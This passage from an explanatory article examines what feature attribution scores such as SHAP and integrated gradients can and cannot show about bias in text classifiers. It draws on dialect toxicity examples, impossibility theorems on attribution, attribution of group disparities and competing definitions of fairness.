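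They present the experiment as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little text in many varieties of AAE. They recommend having people write the translations and having speakers of the dialect annotate the data. Correct labels would also make the test data more reliable. With the current labels, a classifier that stops penalising AAE is marked wrong each time it correctly treats a mislabelled tweet as harmless, so its measured accuracy can fall even when it has improved.

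## What can be inferred from an attribution score

Arguing from word scores that a classifier is biased usually takes three inferences: if "goin" has a high score, the classifier relies on that spelling; if it relies on that spelling, it treats two groups of authors differently; and if it treats them differently, it is unfair. People also argue the reverse, that a classifier is unbiased because identity-linked words have low scores. Any of these inferences can fail even when the others hold.

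### From a score to reliance

A classifier relies on a word if changing the word would change the output, but an auditor could change "goin" in several ways, such as deleting it, respelling it as "going" or replacing it with "leaving". Suppose the probability of "toxic" is 0.4 with "goin", 0.4 with the word deleted and 0.1 with "going", whatever the rest of the text contains. The Shapley value of "goin" is then 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The classifier still responds to dialect, because the standard spelling cuts the probability by three-quarters.

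Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a similar problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

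Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it includes models that behave that way there and are simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let f(t) = t(1 − t), with the input at t = 1 and the baseline at t = 0. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0) = 0. But the slope of f is 1 − 2t, which is −1 at the input, so a small increase in t lowers the output. The function −f and the function that is zero everywhere also have scores of 0, but their slopes at the input are +1 and 0. The three models therefore have the same score even though their outputs respond differently to a small increase in t.

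The score can also change while the behaviour near the input stays the same. If we leave f unchanged from t = 0.5 upwards and replace the rest with a straight line from −c at t = 0 to 0.25 at t = 0.5, the output at the input is still 0, but the output at the baseline is −c. The score is therefore c, which can be any number. The proof likewise keeps the function's behaviour near the input, whatever it is, and changes the function further away to give the score any chosen value. If there are many features, a model that depends on only one of them reduces to this case by linearity.

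Now suppose an auditor has to decide from the score alone whether a model reacts to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that reacts, and specificity is the probability of clearing a model that doesn't. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

An auditor who ignored the score and tossed a coin would get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This is a worst-case result because Bilodeau and colleagues measure sensitivity and specificity on the models that the auditor judges least accurately. If a rule is right about 999 of 1,000 possible classifiers and always wrong about the last, only the last one counts. The theorem is therefore compatible with the tests in which integrated gradients found most of the words planted in an LSTM. Good results like these depend on which models training tends to produce, so researchers have to check them again for each kind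 of model.

Attributions can also perform poorly on average. One example is the set of models f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for models of this type, but the figure depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline point at 0.87, the signs would disagree only about 1% of the time.

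Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were mostly close to chance at identifying whether, and in which direction, changing a feature by up to 10% of its range affected the output. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. These results are a poor guide to how often word scores mislead, because none of the data was text and swapping one word for another is a much larger change than the ones tested.

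The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover a word that a method treats as either present or absent. If the output depends on that word alone, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of deleting it. Errors then come from interactions between words, as when "yup" and "goin" each scored −0.5 although deleting either one changed nothing. The score compares "goin" with the baseline, so it places no limit on the effect of respelling the word as "going".

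Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. This can take many runs for images. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%, even for models whose output never changes faster than their inputs. Testing words takes far fewer runs, since respelling all the suspected dialect markers at once requires one extra run per text.

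Direct tests matter most when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer, who can make a model show low scores on words it still uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues more generally that explanations computed afterwards, without access to the model's internals, cannot reliably certify a model as fair. An outside auditor should therefore ask to run texts through the classifier instead of accepting a list of scores.

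### Proxies that can replace each other

A score can be right about one trained classifier and wrong about the next. If "yup" and "goin" tend to occur in the same tweets, training can put most of the weight on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such interchangeable features can have all of the following properties:

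- **Faithful:** if a feature has a higher attribution than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** every pair of features has an order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

The proof supposes that "goin" has the higher attribution in one model and "yup" in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. The main assumption is that both kinds of model occur. Caraker and colleagues show that they do if the two features are statistically symmetrical and the training method has no built-in preference between them. Each order then occurs in half of all training runs.

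Real words are never perfectly symmetrical. If the average difference between two words' scores equals one standard deviation of that difference across training runs, the order reverses in about 16% of runs. Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a set of loan records, Caraker and colleagues found correlated features whose order was stable because one was clearly more important.

Their evidence on text is limited. They trained 50 tree-based classifiers on word frequencies in newsgroup posts. Only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of the models, yet the top-scoring word was unstable in 60% of the posts. They also fine-tuned a small transformer on film reviews five times and found that 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words had an unstable order. They ranked those words by attention weight, so the second result may be weak evidence of which words the classifier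 used. They call this result preliminary.

Caraker and colleagues argue that if a proxy for a protected group is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance, a fairness audit of a single model has a 50% chance of flagging the proxy. This is true of claims about a training method or next month's retrained version, but it is misleading for an audit of one classifier already in use. If that classifier happens to have put its weight on "goin", it does rely on "goin", and recomputing the exact scores will give the same ranking.

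For dialect, the ranking of the two spellings also matters less than their joint effect on authors, which could be the same in every training run. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over about 25 training runs and reporting ties, which here would mean treating "yup" and "goin" as a single proxy.

Instability matters more when a person receives the top-scoring feature as a reason for a decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated a loan system with several correlated kinds of income and trained 25 versions of the model. For 43.2% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the version. A platform that told users which word got their post removed could easily have the same problem.

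### From reliance to a disparity

A classifier can rely on dialect and treat the groups more equally because of it. Suppose that a slur which group B has reclaimed appears in 10% of B's harmless posts and 1% of A's. A classifier that ignores dialect flags every post with the slur and 5% of other harmless posts. Its false positive rates are

B: 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 5% = 14.5%

A: 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%

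Another classifier does the same, except that it doesn't flag posts with the slur if they also have several markers of B's dialect. Suppose 80% of B's harmless posts with the slur have these markers, and none of A's do. B's false positive rate falls to 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%, while A's stays at 5.95%, so the gap shrinks from 8.55 percentage points to 0.55.

The dialect markers score zero in the classifier with the large gap and have substantial scores in the one with the small gap. An auditor who preferred low scores for dialect would choose the wrong classifier. Looking at individual mistakes might not help either. Balkır and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know about reclaimed slurs may see a slur highlighted in a harmless post and think the flag was justified.

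The classifier that uses dialect would miss real attacks that combine the slur with dialect markers. A classifier can also rely on a word with no visible effect on group rates, as when De-Arteaga and colleagues' network assigned attention to "women" in occupations with little or no gap.

A gap can also arise when no single word has a large effect. Suppose 40 features of spelling and style each add 0.05 to the log-odds of "toxic", and each occurs in 50% of B's posts and 10% of A's. On average, a post from B has 20 of these features, which add 1.0 to its log-odds, and a post from A has 4, which add 0.2. Suppose also that the rest of a harmless post contributes an amount that is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. If every post has its group's average number of features, a classifier with its cut-off at even odds flags 16% of B's harmless posts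 and 4% of A's.

Deleting any one of the 40 features from B's posts would lower B's false positive rate by only about 0.6 points. Insults would top a word ranking, as in the earlier example with ten dialect features.

Low scores for protected terms are equally weak evidence of equal treatment. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) criticises papers that treat low importance of a protected feature as a guarantee of demographic parity. Low importance doesn't guarantee parity, because other features may carry the same information. It isn't necessary for parity either, because when the groups' true rates differ, a classifier may have to use group information to give both groups the same rate of positive predictions.

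### Attributing the gap itself

Instead of explaining predictions and then guessing what they imply for groups, a researcher can calculate Shapley values for the disparity. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Multiply each person's output by 1/p(A) if the person belongs to group A and by −1/p(B) if they belong to group B, where p is the group's share of the data. Averaged over everyone, the result is A's average output minus B's.
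2. Calculate Shapley values for each person's weighted output.
3. Average each feature's values over everyone.

The weight is the same for all members of a group, so the calculation simplifies to

share(i) = average of s(i) in group A − average of s(i) in group B

where s(i) is the ordinary signed Shapley value of feature i. The shares of all the features add up to the difference in average output. If the outputs are probabilities and the classifier picks its labels at random according to them, the size of this difference is the expected DPD.

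In the example with 40 style features, each feature raises B's average log-odds relative to A's by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.02. Each share is small, but the 40 shares add up to 0.8, which is the whole gap in average log-odds.

Begley and colleagues tested the method on census records, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they retrained the model to remove the influence of sex on its output, the share of sex fell to zero, and the shares of marital status and family relationship rose. But the model made the same prediction as before for more than 98% of the test cases, and the DPD fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. An auditor who checked only the score for sex would have thought the problem was solved.

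They also trained a correction to the original model, meant to bring the DPD close to zero. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and family relationship almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other features. This is a real example of a model reducing a disparity partly by using the protected attribute, much like the classifier that uses dialect to recognise a reclaimed slur.

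According to Balkır and colleagues, methods of this kind worked only on small tables in 2022, and extending them to text was an open problem. The subtraction doesn't depend on tables, though. It requires signed scores from a complete method, a baseline with the same output for every text, and each author's group. A researcher could add up a word's scores over all of B's texts, divide by the number of texts, do the same for A and subtract. If only harmless texts were used, the results for all words would add up to the difference between the groups' average toxicity scores on those texts, which is closer to a gap in false positives.

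The method would still divide credit between interchangeable words in ways that don't predict the effect of deleting one, and it would still give no score to a missing "are". The shares divide a gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in yes-or-no decisions. Even if a word has a large share, removing it and retraining may not shrink the gap by that amount, because the new model can switch to other features, as the census model did.

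A variant of the method allows for "resolving variables", which are grounds on which treating people differently doesn't count as unfair. The gap then includes only differences between people who are alike in those respects. For a CV classifier, years of experience might be a resolving variable. The user must decide whether a specialism or a career break should also be one, which is a moral question.

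### From a disparity to unfairness

Fairness can be seen as depending on a classifier's outcomes or on the process that leads to them. Balkır and colleagues use a CV sorter as an example. On the outcome view, the sorter might be fair if it accepts the same share of each group or makes equally accurate decisions about both. On the process view, it has to base its decisions on skills and not on features closely tied to group membership, such as names and pronouns. Balkır and colleagues relate the outcome view to the legal concept of disparate impact, where a rule harms one group more than another, and the process view to disparate treatment, where a decision depends on the protected attribute itself.

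Most measures of disparity concern outcomes, while attributions are supposed to reveal something about the process by which a model reaches them. Balkır and colleagues think this mismatch is one reason explanation methods have contributed little to fairness research on text. Researchers lack a better definition of a fair process, so they usually check whether a model uses words such as "she". At best, this check leads to a model that ignores those words, which has the same weaknesses as scrubbing them from the text.

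Nejadgholi and colleagues propose a broader definition, under which a classifier is unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups compared with others. They compare this to the court case in which Harvard was accused of giving less weight to Asian American applicants' achievements. Their results show that the two definitions can lead to different conclusions about a real system, since the toxicity classifier they studied still used sentiment differently for different groups after its developers had worked to improve its outcomes.

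The views also disagree about the classifier that uses dialect to interpret a slur. Its false positive rates are nearly equal, so it does well on one common measure of outcomes, but it fails a process test that forbids any use of dialect. Read literally, Nejadgholi and colleagues' definition would also count against it, because the slur has less influence when the post is in B's dialect. The word often means something different in that dialect, though, so giving it the same weight everywhere would hardly be equal treatment. The outcome view seems more sensible in this case, provided that the classifier doesn't miss many more attacks.

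To judge whether an identity-linked word is legitimate evidence, one can check whether it predicts the label within each group. In the marker-word example, "yup" fails this check because it only helps the classifier guess the author's group. A word such as "diabetes" may be more common in women's biographies than in men's, but it could still help to distinguish male nurses from other men, because it is also related to the person's work.

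Passing this check doesn't rule out bias. "Assist" may suggest a junior job in men's and women's CVs alike. But if women hold more junior jobs partly because employers have passed them over, a classifier that marks down "assist" will disadvantage them again. Balkır and colleagues similarly argue that the association between gender and occupation is a real pattern that will hold in many datasets, so methods that remove accidental correlations won't remove it. Researchers have to decide that they don't want a model to reproduce it.

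Deck and colleagues argue that a ban on using protected features also rests on a moral assumption. The ban makes much more sense if differences between groups result from people's own choices than if they result from injustice. In their example, some applicants can afford coaching and repeat attempts at admission tests, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that knows the group could then be both more accurate and fairer. They also cite research on hate speech in which allowing for differences in the language used against different groups improved both accuracy and fairness.

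Public opinion is another possible guide to which features are legitimate. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe a study by Grgić-Hlača and others that asked people about software that predicts reoffending. People generally thought it was fair to use a defendant's criminal history but unfair to use their family's. Similar surveys could ask about hobbies in CVs or dialect in posts, though popular agreement wouldn't make a feature fair to the people it disadvantages.

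Much of the literature skips these questions. Deck and colleagues examined what 175 articles say about explanations and fairness, and found seven kinds of claim: that explanations promote fairness in general; help people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it and judge it for themselves; make systems seem fairer; and let people apply their own ideas of fairness. These claims were often vague, lacked a moral justification for the kind of fairness meant, or went beyond what the methods can do. The database search ended in September 2022, so the survey may be less accurate about newer work.

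The least reassuring claim is that explanations make systems seem fairer. Deck and colleagues cite one study in which people's judgements of fairness depended mainly on whether the decision favoured them, and another in which explanations increased trust even though the scenario presented the model as unfair. They argue that the aim should be for people to consider a system fair only when it is.

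They also object to judging a process's fairness only by which features a model uses. They cite an older theory from research on organisations that lists six requirements for a fair process: consistency, accuracy, ethical conduct, representation of those affected, suppression of bias and the possibility of correction. Word scores may help suppress bias, but they do little for someone who needs a way to appeal against the removal of a harmless post.

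Deck and colleagues want claims about explanations and fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method serves it and who benefits. The claim that a classifier is biased because "goin" has a high score meets at most the first of these requirements. A better claim would be that respelling ten dialect markers in harmless tweets lowers the false positive rate for speakers of African American English by a stated amount, and that this matters to them because the platform removes flagged posts. Readers could then check the measurement and argue separately about whether the remaining difference is acceptable.
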